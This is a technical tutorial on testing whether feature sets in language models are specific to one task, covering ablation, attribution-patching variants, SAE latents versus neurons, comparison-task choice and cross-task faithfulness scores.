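# How to Test Whether a Feature Set in a Language Model Is Specific to One Task

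## What it means for a feature set to be specific to a task

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. In much of this work, researchers choose something a language model can do, such as making a verb agree with its subject, search the model for the internal features that matter for it, and present those features as the model's mechanism for that task. Their evidence usually comes from the same task. For instance, they show that the model starts to get verbs wrong when they switch the features off. But a set of features that the model needs for everything it does would also pass this test. A set is *specific* to verb agreement only if verb agreement depends on it and other tasks mostly do not, so researchers have to test it on other tasks as well.

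### What there is to select inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token, it carries a long vector of numbers from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the *residual stream* and treats it as a shared channel. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned for that token, and every layer adds to it. The layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, which is a small feedforward network) transforms the information at each token separately. Heads and MLP blocks take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, so a head in the second layer can directly influence an MLP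 block in the twentieth. The numbers that a given text produces at any of these points are the model's *activations*.

Researchers can divide this machinery into large or small parts. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, has 26 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, for a total of 234 components. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Tracing* that components of this size play many unrelated roles. Gemma-2-2B's 239,616 MLP neurons are much smaller, but neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a model that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept across many neurons.

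A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x) \ge 0$ is how strongly that direction is present on this input. The pair is called a *latent*. The vector $b$ is a constant, and the error term $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Training favours a small error with only a few latents active at once, and many of the resulting latents match something a person can name, such as plural nouns.

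A *feature* is any direction or unit inside the model that a researcher can switch off or alter separately. Today the word usually means an SAE latent. A *feature set* is a group of features that someone has selected as important for one task, and people call it a *circuit* when they include the connections between the features.

The error term can be large. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, inserted a published suite of SAEs into Gemma-2-2B. They computed the error on the ordinary input and held it fixed, so the model's output stays exactly the same until someone changes a latent. On their prompts, the error accounted for 6% of the variance of the activation at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22. A feature set made only of latents therefore misses about half of the variance at layer 22.

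### Tasks, ablation, and two ways to depend on something

"Task" has a narrow meaning in this work. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, define it by its inputs, its expected outputs and a metric. For subject-verb agreement a *clean input* is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for *are*. The matching *counterfactual input* (many papers write "corrupted") is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for *is*. The metric is

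$$m = p(\text{plural verb}) - p(\text{singular verb}),$$

which should be high on the clean input and negative on the counterfactual one. Hanna and colleagues want the metric to be continuous so that partial damage shows up. They also want tasks that the model can actually do, since otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Boolean Logic, one of the tasks in Li and Subramani's study, illustrates the second point: Gemma-2-2B got 51% of the answers right where only two answers were possible, so no ablation could lower its accuracy by much.

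The choice of counterfactual determines what the task is. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between them picks out the parts of the model that tell one leader from the other. It misses the parts that establish that the answer should be a country, because both prompts call for one. The agreement pair has the same limit. Both of its prompts are English noun phrases that need a verb, so a feature set found by contrasting them concerns grammatical number and leaves out most of what the model needs to finish the sentence.

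Researchers *ablate* a feature by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input, to remove the information it carries. A feature set is *necessary* for a task if performance collapses when they ablate the set and leave the rest of the model intact. It is *sufficient* if performance remains high when they keep the set and ablate everything else.

Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a toy circuit that has two parts, A and B. If the output needs both parts, A is necessary because ablating it destroys the behaviour, but A is not sufficient without B. If either part is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, because B still produces the output when A is ablated. Real models contain this second kind of arrangement. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete a sentence like "John and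 Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". When researchers ablate an attention head that supplies the name, a backup head partly compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. An ablation can therefore make an important feature look minor, and this can happen on every task in a specificity test.

### The claim and its two parts

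A feature set is specific to task A, relative to a named list of comparison tasks, if A depends substantially on the set and each comparison task depends on it much less. Task A is the *source task*, the one for which researchers found the set, and the tasks on which they then try the set are *test tasks*. The researcher has to choose and defend thresholds for "substantially" and "much less". The list of comparison tasks is also part of the claim, because a set may be specific to subject-verb agreement relative to arithmetic but not relative to another grammatical task.

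So the claim has two parts: the set must have weight on A, and there must be a contrast between A and the others. Li and Subramani found many sets with the first and without the second. They worked with six tasks and five models of two to four billion parameters, and for each task they collected the heads and MLP blocks that ranked in the top 10% for importance on at least half of a thousand prompts. Ablating such a set cost the model, on average, 56% of its normal accuracy over and above the damage from a random set of the same size and make-up. That is a lot of weight. But ablating the set of some *other* task did almost the same damage, and the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. (A second method of ranking components gave a larger difference, 5.4 points, and sets that mattered far less, at 11%.)

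Researchers often don't test whether disabling part of a model harms only the task in question. Zhang and colleagues (2024) located a "core linguistic region" of model parameters and showed that zeroing it harms the model in many languages. Hanna and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues did not check whether other abilities were spared, so the region could be crucial for language or for the model's abilities in general.

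A set can also lack weight. Suppose that removing a set costs one point of accuracy on A and nothing on any other task. A barely depends on the set, even though the contrast with other tasks is extremely high as a ratio. Li and Subramani found a set without weight among SAE latents for IOI in Gemma-2-2B. They ablated the 256 latents that mattered on at least half of the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Ablating the most important tenth of the latents for each prompt separately, a larger set, cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making the name over a hundred thousand times less likely. Their explanation is that the shared latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. It would therefore be wrong to call the 256 latents the model's IOI mechanism, whatever their effect on other tasks.

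### Two weaker claims that pass for specificity

Ablations are needed even when a feature set looks specific based on when its features fire, that is, when their activation is above zero. For example, a latent that fires only on agreement prompts looks like an agreement latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a response to Anthropic's SAE research, describes that research's notion of specificity as the probability that a feature is relevant given that it activates.

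If a latent is exactly zero on every prompt of task B, setting it to zero changes nothing on B, which establishes half of the causal claim. How much the latent matters on A remains open, and the evidence is discouraging. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, took the tokens that each latent's direction stands for in the model's vocabulary and gave the latent two scores. One measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent fires, and the other measures how far amplifying the latent makes the model produce them. Latents rarely scored high on both. A latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" scored 0.82 for firing and 0.000005 for effect. A "hair" latent in layer 22 scored 0 for firing and 0.81 for effect. The effect score is narrow, because an early latent can matter through later parts of the model without promoting its own tokens, but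 the results still show that firing is a poor guide to what a latent does to the output.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. In it, AI agents searched 131,072 latents in one layer of a larger Gemma model for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The latents that the agent Kimi K3 chose separated on-topic from off-topic texts nearly as well as expert-chosen ones did (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). When the benchmark added the latents' directions to the residual stream, Kimi K3's choices moved the output towards the concept only about half as far (30.3 against 57.8). Some of that difference may come from the strength of the intervention, which Tan and colleagues calibrated for the agents' latents but left at a fixed reference value for the experts'. But *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*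 (2026) also found, across several tasks and methods, that the latents whose activation correlated best with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it. All three works study steering, which adds a feature, whereas ablation removes one, so they are only indirect evidence about ablation.

If features also fire elsewhere, only less strongly than on A, the difference may not show that they are specific to A. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) selected "language network neurons" by the difference between their activations on sentences and on lists of non-words, and found that zeroing them harmed the model. Hanna and colleagues respond that some neurons have activations up to twenty times larger than others in their layer. Such neurons will show large differences between almost any two kinds of text, and even slight damage to them is disastrous for the whole model. Selecting neurons by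 their activations could include these and produce a set that every task depends on.

The other weaker claim is that task A's set shares few members with the sets for other tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured this for ten tasks in five models. Five of the tasks were formal (getting the grammar or word form right, as in verb agreement) and five were functional (for example, recalling a country's capital). For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for pairs of one formal and one functional task, so by this measure the formal tasks hardly form a group. But when they ran each circuit on the other tasks with the rest of the model ablated, the formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. Two sets with few members in common can evidently still partly perform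 each other's tasks.

A component that belongs to one task's set and not another's is not necessarily specific to the first task. Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated only the heads and MLP blocks that were in one task's set but not in its partner's. For five of the six tasks, this damaged the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where the ablation removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, which is about as close as heads and MLP blocks came to being specific. Because the tasks were compared in pairs, a component missing from the partner's set could still belong to a third task's set, which probably explains some of the damage. Overlap is still a useful hint. In the same study, the sets of heads and MLP blocks overlapped heavily and showed almost no specificity, while the sets of single neurons had almost no members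 in common, and ablating them did far more damage to their own task than to others.

### Who needs specificity, and whether to expect it

The most direct use of a task-specific feature set is editing a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professions apart on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly, then removed its reliance on gender by ablating the features that a human judged irrelevant to the task. The quality of such an edit depends on how causally specific the features are, because ablating them also harms anything else that depends on them. Li and Subramani raise the same concern about methods that change a stored fact by rewriting particular weight matrices, because those matrices may support many other behaviours.

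Monitoring instead requires a feature that fires only on what it is meant to detect, and it hardly matters whether ablating the feature would change the output. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers a scheme that shuts an AI down when its "code error" feature fires too much, and rejects it because that feature also fires on many things that are not code errors. Explanation needs the same kind of specificity as editing, because a reader learns little about addition from an account of how a model adds numbers if every task needs the features in that account.

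It is less clear that a good model *should* have task-specific parts. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) list the expected benefits of subnetworks with definite functions, such as easier interpretation and less interference between old and new learning. But they want these functions to be *reusable*, and they treat it as a failing that common networks do not reuse them. Li and Subramani consider the possibility that training language models also favours general routines, such as looking something up in the prompt or binding a name to a role. A model that applies such routines in new contexts would generalise better. The verb agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found seem to be an example. The circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") shares much of its content with the one for agreement across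 a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Both detect the number of the subject and carry it past the intervening words. Neither feature set would be specific relative to the other task, and a model that needed a separate mechanism for each would be worse.

Shared parts can also be much more generic. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to the sets for all six of their tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose function they did not analyse. The other three were attention heads, one of which directed most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Components like these may be necessary for both addition and science questions even if the two tasks have no method in common.

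## Choosing the feature set and the comparison tasks

Researchers first choose a feature set and the tasks to compare it on. To build the set, they decide whether a "feature" is an attention head, a neuron or an SAE latent, estimate how much each feature matters, and combine the estimates from many prompts. Any of these choices, including the choice of tasks, can make the set look more or less specific than it is.

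### Estimating how much each feature matters

The most direct method is activation patching, which overwrites one activation and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Marks and colleagues define the *indirect effect* of a feature on a metric $m$ as

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a')\big) - m(x),$$

where $x$ is the clean input, $a$ is the feature's activation on it, and $a'$ is its activation on the counterfactual input. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a = a')$ means that the researcher sets the activation to $a'$ by hand. If $x$ is "The keys on the cabinet" and the feature carries the plural, the model now prefers *are* less strongly, and the effect is negative. Some features have positive effects, because they normally push the model away from the right answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, rank by absolute size so that the set includes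 these too.

This takes a lot of compute, because every feature needs its own run of the model on every prompt. The SAEs that Li and Subramani inserted into Gemma-2-2B have 425,984 latents in total. Latents with the same activation on both inputs can't have an effect, so they can be skipped, but that still leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 per prompt. A thousand prompts would therefore take more than ten million runs.

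*Attribution patching* replaces all these runs with a linear estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{AtP}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{x}.$$

Attribution patching takes the slope of the metric $m$ at the clean input and assumes it stays the same all the way to $a'$, the feature's activation on the counterfactual. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every feature at once. But the assumption fails where the metric is flat. Suppose $m$ rises one for one with the feature's activation $a$ until $a = 1$ and then stays level, and $a$ is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers $m$ by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at 3 is zero.

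Marks and colleagues found the linear estimate accurate for most latents but too low in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that it underestimated the importance of the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which the model needs for verb agreement. Circuits built using the estimate could not do the task at all until they had about 1,000 connections.

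Their repair, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points between the two inputs. They designed it to score connections ("edges"), but it works for features as well:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{IG}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{\partial m\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{N}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a}.$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual inputs, and $N$ is usually 5. In the toy example, if $a$ changes in step with the embeddings, the five points are 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. The slope is 1 at two of them and 0 at the rest, so the estimate is $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$, close to the true $-1$. On all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, EAP-IG scores correlated with the true effects at above 0.8. However, individual estimates were not reliably closer to the truth than the earlier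 method's, and EAP-IG was generally better at picking out the most important connections only among the top 50 or so. EAP-IG is therefore useful for finding the features that matter most, but it measures the size of their effects poorly.

Slopes also become noisy in deep networks. *Relevance patching* (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, introduced, keeps the difference in activation and replaces the slope with a coefficient $\rho_a$:

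$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\mathrm{RelP}}(a) = (a' - a)\,\rho_a.$$

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that distributes the output score backwards through the network while trying to keep the total constant from layer to layer. In practice, this is a backward pass that treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation step. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also needs only one backward pass. Because it holds attention weights constant, it leaves out any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

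Other work looks for the features that fast estimates miss. *AtP* (2024) traces many misses to saturated attention, where gradients predict effects poorly, and to positive and negative effects that cancel. It recomputes the attention weights exactly to address saturation, and randomly drops parts of the backward pass to address cancellation. Researchers can also use its check for missed features, which is to patch random groups of low-ranked features and see whether any group has a large effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes scoring every component with a fast estimate, flagging the unreliable scores, and adding a second-order correction only to those.

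EAP-IG and RelP often select quite different feature sets for the same task. The specificity test scores each set with real ablations, so a bad ranking produces a worse set but does not make its score less accurate.

### From many rankings to one set

Each prompt gives its own ranking. One way to combine them is to average each feature's estimated effect over all prompts and keep the features whose average exceeds a threshold, as Marks and colleagues do. When their prompts share a template, they treat the same latent at different positions in the sentence as separate features. Features tied to a position don't work for a specificity test, because "the plural latent at the second word" has no counterpart in an addition problem. For texts without a template, they sum each latent's effects over all positions before averaging over prompts, so the resulting set can be ablated on any task.

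Li and Subramani count prompts instead. For each prompt $i$ they take the top $K\%$ of features, $C_i$, and then keep the features that appear in at least a share $P$ of these per-prompt sets:

$$S_P = \Big\{c : \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\} \ge P\Big\}.$$

The two rules can disagree. A feature with an effect of 10 on one prompt in ten and no effect on the others has an average effect of 1, so averaging ranks it above a feature with an effect of 0.9 on every prompt. A consensus rule with $P = 50\%$ drops the first feature and keeps the second, if 0.9 is in the top $K\%$. Consensus sets therefore capture more of what a task's prompts have in common and less of what determines the answer to a particular prompt. This is why the 256 latents shared across IOI prompts did not matter for getting the name right.

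Researchers then need to score the set on prompts that they did not use to select it. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task for selection and kept 200 others for scoring. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some features rank near the top because of quirks in the selection prompts. If researchers score the set on the same prompts, these features inflate its effect on the source task but not on other tasks, because they were selected only for the source task. This makes the set look more specific than it is. Trying several values of $K$ and $P$ and reporting those with the largest contrast creates the same problem, and requires a third group of prompts.

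New prompts can cause problems if they use different words. Marks and colleagues found that features in early layers often respond to particular words, and that their held-out sentences did not always contain the same ones, so they left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation.

### Heads, neurons or latents

Li and Subramani give the most direct comparison of different units. Their five models are Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction-tuned version of each, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The six tasks are listed below with the range of the five models' accuracies on the selection prompts.

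| Task | What the model has to do | How the counterfactual differs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Complete "Compute: 47 + 63 =" | A different sum | 80–100% |
| Boolean Logic | Complete "Evaluate: true and (false or true) =" | One element changed so that the answer flips | 57–88% |
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | The two names swapped | 100% |
| CopyColors | Pick the colour of an object described in the prompt, from options A to D | The options reordered | 98–100% |
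| ARC Easy | Answer a multiple-choice science question | The options reordered | 82–94% |
| ARC Challenge | Answer a harder question of the same kind | The options reordered | 57–84% |

To measure how consistent a task's set is, they ask what fraction of each prompt's own top features it covers:

$$\mathrm{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

With $K = 10\%$, $P = 50\%$ and EAP-IG, the median over models and tasks was 88.6% for attention heads and MLP blocks, and 3.9% for single neurons. With RelP, the medians were 78.4% and 4.5%. So a neuron set that researchers present as "the" mechanism for a task typically contains less than 5% of the neurons that rank as important on any one prompt.

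The high figure for heads and blocks is less impressive than it looks, at least in the Gemma models. The top 10% of Gemma-2-2B's 234 components is 24 components, and on addition prompts an average of 23.7 of these were MLP blocks, out of only 26 in the model. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, whatever the prompts are about. Sets for unrelated tasks will therefore overlap too, which helps to explain their lack of specificity.

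In Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents mostly did not combine the consistency of large components with the precision of small ones. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. SAEs with four times as many latents did not raise reuse further on the three tasks that Li and Subramani checked. The sets averaged 226 latents and 2,242 neurons, and ablating either kind did similar damage.

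The selection rule itself made the latent sets roughly ten times smaller than the neuron sets. For neurons, $K = 10\%$ meant a tenth of all the neurons in the model, or about 24,000 per prompt. For latents, it meant a tenth of those with a nonzero score, or between about 1,100 and 3,100. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that these tasks need 2,242 neurons.

The size of a circuit also depends on what counts as a neuron. Marks and colleagues needed about 500 latents and error terms, or about 50,000 neurons, to account for half of Gemma-2-2B's performance on verb agreement. But for MLP blocks, they counted each coordinate of the block's *output* as a neuron. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the activations inside the block, before its last matrix mixes them. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits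 about 100 times smaller. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's performance.

So neurons are a serious alternative to latents, and they avoid some problems. An SAE leaves an error term, and it may also split one concept into several narrow latents or fail to activate a general latent where a more specific one activates instead. The error term is a particular problem in a specificity test because Marks and colleagues allow error terms into their circuits as if they were single features. Each one is a whole vector of unexplained activity that other tasks may well depend on, so it makes sense to run the test with and without error terms. Latents have the clear advantage of being easier for people to interpret. Crowdworkers rated latents from a small model, Pythia-70M, significantly more interpretable than its neurons.

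### Choosing the comparison tasks

A set found for verb agreement could affect other tasks for several reasons, and different comparison tasks expose different ones.

| Comparison task | Example | What it rules out if the set has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| A near relative | Agreement across a relative clause | The set serves agreement in general |
| An unrelated task in the same format | "Tirana, the capital of" | The set serves the completion of short phrases |
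| An unrelated task in another format | "Compute: 47 + 63 =" | Any prompt with a definite answer needs the set |
| General text | Ordinary paragraphs, scored on every next word | The model needs the set to predict text at all |

A large effect on a closely related task doesn't necessarily refute the claim of specificity, because the researcher may only have named the task too narrowly. Closely related tasks are also a check on the test itself. If a set affects no other task, the test may be unable to detect sharing between tasks. Hanna and colleagues added three tasks for this reason, including two variants of a task in which the model has to pick a later year than the one given. They expected circuits to transfer between the variants, and the circuits did.

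Comparison tasks in the same format as the original task are easy to forget, but they help show whether a feature set handles the format or the subject matter. In the multiple-choice tasks above, CopyColors and both ARC tasks, the counterfactual reorders the options and leaves the question unchanged. The two prompts therefore differ in which letter goes with the answer, and colours or science matter only indirectly. Under RelP, the CopyColors and ARC sets of heads and MLP blocks shared between 46% and 86% of their combined members. A researcher who found a set on ARC and compared it only with addition and IOI could easily conclude that it stores scientific knowledge when it actually reads answer letters.

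A shared format can be hard to tell from a shared operation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied SAE latents in one layer of Gemma-2-2B on four tasks whose rule or pattern is in the prompt. The model had to copy the word that followed an earlier sequence, give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, apply made-up rules ("Every storpist is a stopin"), or translate a word after a few examples. For each task, they selected the latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts, and they applied a similar requirement within groups of prompts that shared a template or mapping. This left 4 to 78 latents, depending on the task and the type of SAE.

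In one type of SAE, the copying set had five latents and the labelling set had nine. Hoang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.40, which means the sets shared four latents. Each set matters for its own task. For example, ablating the nine labelling latents cut labelling accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other latents with similar activity left it at about 94%. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the shared latents support a general ability to retrieve and use information from the prompt, and that the others may reflect things like format or the type of answer.

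That may be right, but the shared latents could also reflect the prompt format. All four tasks end at a point where a one-word answer comes next, and a latent that fires at every such point, or on nearly all text, would pass the 90% rule. The comparison with a fifth task, recalling which country a city is in, does not rule this out. None of the shared latents appeared in its set, but that task differs in both format and operation, and Hoang and colleagues selected its latents by a different method, based on interventions. A better comparison would keep the examples and the layout of the prompt but make the answer independent of them. Testing on general text would identify the latents that are almost always active.

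The model has to do the comparison tasks well above chance, or ablating the set will seem not to affect them. On Boolean Logic, a two-way choice, Gemma-2-2B got a seemingly tolerable 64% of the selection prompts right, but its baseline in the SAE experiments was only 51%, probably because Li and Subramani scored those on the held-out prompts. Researchers should measure the baseline on the same prompts that they will use for the ablation. They can also drop the prompts that the model gets wrong, as Hoang and colleagues did. Every task then starts at 100%, but the conclusion only covers prompts that the model can already answer.

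### Making the sets comparable

A specificity test usually compares the sets for several tasks, and a larger set will tend to have a larger effect on every task. Using the same $K$ and $P$ for all tasks does not make the sets equally large. In Gemma-2-2B, the neuron set for CopyColors had about 6,870 members and the one for ARC Challenge had about 170. If ablating the CopyColors set hurts some third task more than ablating the ARC Challenge set does, the fortyfold difference in size could fully explain why. Taking the same number of top-ranked features for each task avoids this size difference. But some tasks may need more features than others, so a fixed number could cover all of one task's mechanism but only part of another's.

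The alternative is to match the sets by how well they do on their own tasks. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that retained at least 85% of the model's performance with everything else ablated. Their circuits are therefore about equally good at their own tasks, but they still differ in size. The circuit for naming a thing's category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") was much larger than the others. It retained 61% of performance on naming a capital's country, whereas the circuit for capitals retained only 20% on naming categories. Hanna and colleagues think the larger circuit did better on other tasks because of its size.

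Matching feature sets by size or by score on their own task can bias the comparison, so a careful study would do both and report each set's size and own-task score. If a set looks specific under only one kind of matching, the difference between tasks may come from how the researchers built the sets.

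## Keeping only the feature set and running another task

Once researchers have a feature set for each of several tasks, they can test one task's set on another task. They keep the set for task A intact, ablate the rest of the model, and measure how well the model still performs task B. This measure is the *cross-task faithfulness* of set A on B. If it is high, set A is enough for both tasks, which counts against the claim that the set is specific to A. A low score shows that set A isn't enough for B on its own, but this only weakly supports specificity, because B may still need the set in combination with other features.

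### From prompts to a score

Let A be the task of naming the country that a capital belongs to ("Tirana, the capital of"), and let B be subject-verb agreement. The test has four steps:

1. Run the full model on B's counterfactual prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and store every activation.
2. Run the model on B's clean prompt, "The keys on the cabinet". Leave the features in set A alone and overwrite every other feature with its stored value.
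3. Measure B's metric, which here is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs.
4. Average over many pairs of prompts. Then repeat the measurement with nothing overwritten, and again with everything overwritten.

Task A enters the test only through the choice of features to keep. None of the prompts mentions a capital.

Leaving a feature alone does not mean fixing it at its clean value. The model computes it as usual from whatever reaches it. If a kept feature in layer 10 depends on overwritten features in layer 5, it receives information about "key" even though the prompt contains "keys". Information about the plural can therefore reach the output only along a path that lies entirely inside the set. For a circuit $C$ made of connections, Hanna and colleagues write the input to each component $v$ as

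$$v_{\text{in}} = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} z_u + \sum_{(u,v)\notin C} z'_u,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ is its output on the counterfactual prompt.

When everything is overwritten, the model behaves as if it had read the counterfactual prompt, so it prefers *is*. Write $m_B(S)$ for B's metric when only the set $S$ is intact. The score is then

$$F(A \text{ on } B) = \frac{m_B(\text{set } A) - m_B(\text{empty})}{m_B(\text{full model}) - m_B(\text{empty})}.$$

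Suppose the metric is 0.60 for the full model, −0.50 with everything overwritten, and −0.28 with only set A intact. Then

$$F(A \text{ on } B) = \frac{-0.28 - (-0.50)}{0.60 - (-0.50)} = \frac{0.22}{1.10} = 0.20.$$

By this measure, set A retains 20% of the model's performance on agreement. But the metric is still negative, so the model gives *is* a higher probability than *are* after "The keys on the cabinet". The two verbs would be equally likely at a metric of 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.45, so a middling score can mean that the model does not distinguish the right verb from the wrong one.

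Researchers can also divide by how well B's own set does. The full model's performance then cancels out:

$$\frac{F(A \text{ on } B)}{F(B \text{ on } B)} = \frac{m_B(\text{set } A) - m_B(\text{empty})}{m_B(\text{set } B) - m_B(\text{empty})}.$$

If B's own set has a faithfulness of 0.85, this *relative score* is 0.20 / 0.85, or 0.24. Hanna and colleagues used this score for their first cross-task comparison in 2024. *D06 — Cross-Task Transfer*, an online guide to the test, recommends a ratio of the same form.

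The two versions are close when every set does its own task well, but they can differ when a set does its own task poorly. Suppose that researchers keep the top 100 latents for each task, and that set B scores only 0.30 on task B while set A scores 0.24. The ordinary score suggests that set A is of little use for task B. But the relative score is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80, so set A achieves 80% of set B's score. The relative score alone would hide the fact that neither set does task B well, so it makes sense to report both versions, along with each set's score on its own task.

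Neither version has to fall between 0 and 1. A negative score means the model does worse on B with set A intact than with everything overwritten. This can happen if set A contains features that push the model away from the right answer on B but lacks the features that normally outweigh them. The mixture of clean and counterfactual activations may also disrupt the model, since no ordinary prompt produces it. An ordinary score above 1 means the model does better on B with only set A intact than it does in full, which suggests the ablation removed features that work against B. A relative score above 1 means only that the model does better on B with set A than with B's own set, which can easily happen if set A is large.

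All these numbers also depend on the replacement values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model can greatly change faithfulness scores.

### The first results, in GPT-2 small

Before this test, researchers mostly compared the circuits for two tasks by counting the parts they shared. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues proposed running each circuit on the other tasks instead. They used circuits from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Each circuit retained at least 85% of the model's performance on its own task.

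The circuits for variants of Greater-Than, the task of picking a later year, did well on each other's prompts, as expected. The circuits for Capital-Country and Country-Capital, which require the same facts in opposite directions, did too.

Less similar tasks produced the lopsided scores mentioned earlier. The category-naming circuit scored 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit scored only 0.20 on category naming. The two scores need not match, because they come from different prompts, metrics and sets of intact features. If a second task requires everything the first does and more, its feature set can perform both tasks, while the first task's set can perform only the first.

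A large feature set can produce the same pattern without any such relation between the tasks. By definition, the empty set scores 0 and the full model scores 1 on every task. If researchers keep adding features to a set, it must therefore eventually score 1 on every task, whichever one they selected it for.

Besides comparing a set with control sets of the same size, researchers can measure faithfulness on A and B as they add features in order of importance for A. If the set is specific, faithfulness on A should approach 1 long before faithfulness on B does. If the two rise together, the highest-ranked features are mostly ones that both tasks use.

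### Ten tasks in five larger models

In their later study, Hanna and colleagues used the test on a question from neuroscience. The human brain appears to have a "language network", a group of regions that respond to sentences but not to things like arithmetic or computer code, though some neuroscientists dispute how sharp this division is. If language models have a similar division, circuits for formal tasks should resemble one another and differ from circuits for functional tasks. These are the ten tasks:

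| Group | Task | Prompt and expected answer | How the counterfactual differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": *are* | Singular subject |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | "The heroine went home because": *she* | *Hero* in place of *heroine* |
| Formal | Negative polarity | "The customer that the managers liked has": *never*, not *ever* | Begins with "No customer", which allows *ever* |
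| Formal | Category naming | "Roses are a type of": *flower* | Something from another category |
| Formal | Wug test | "First, there was one trult. Now there are two": *trults* | "One" and "two" exchanged |
| Functional | IOI | Name the person who receives something | An unrelated name for the giver's second mention |
| Functional | Entity tracking | Say which object is in Box F | Asks about a different object's box |
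| Functional | Coloured objects | Say what colour the textbook is | Different colours and a different object |
| Functional | Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18": 43 or later | Start year ends in 01 |
| Functional | Country-Capital | "France, whose capital,": *Paris* | Another country |

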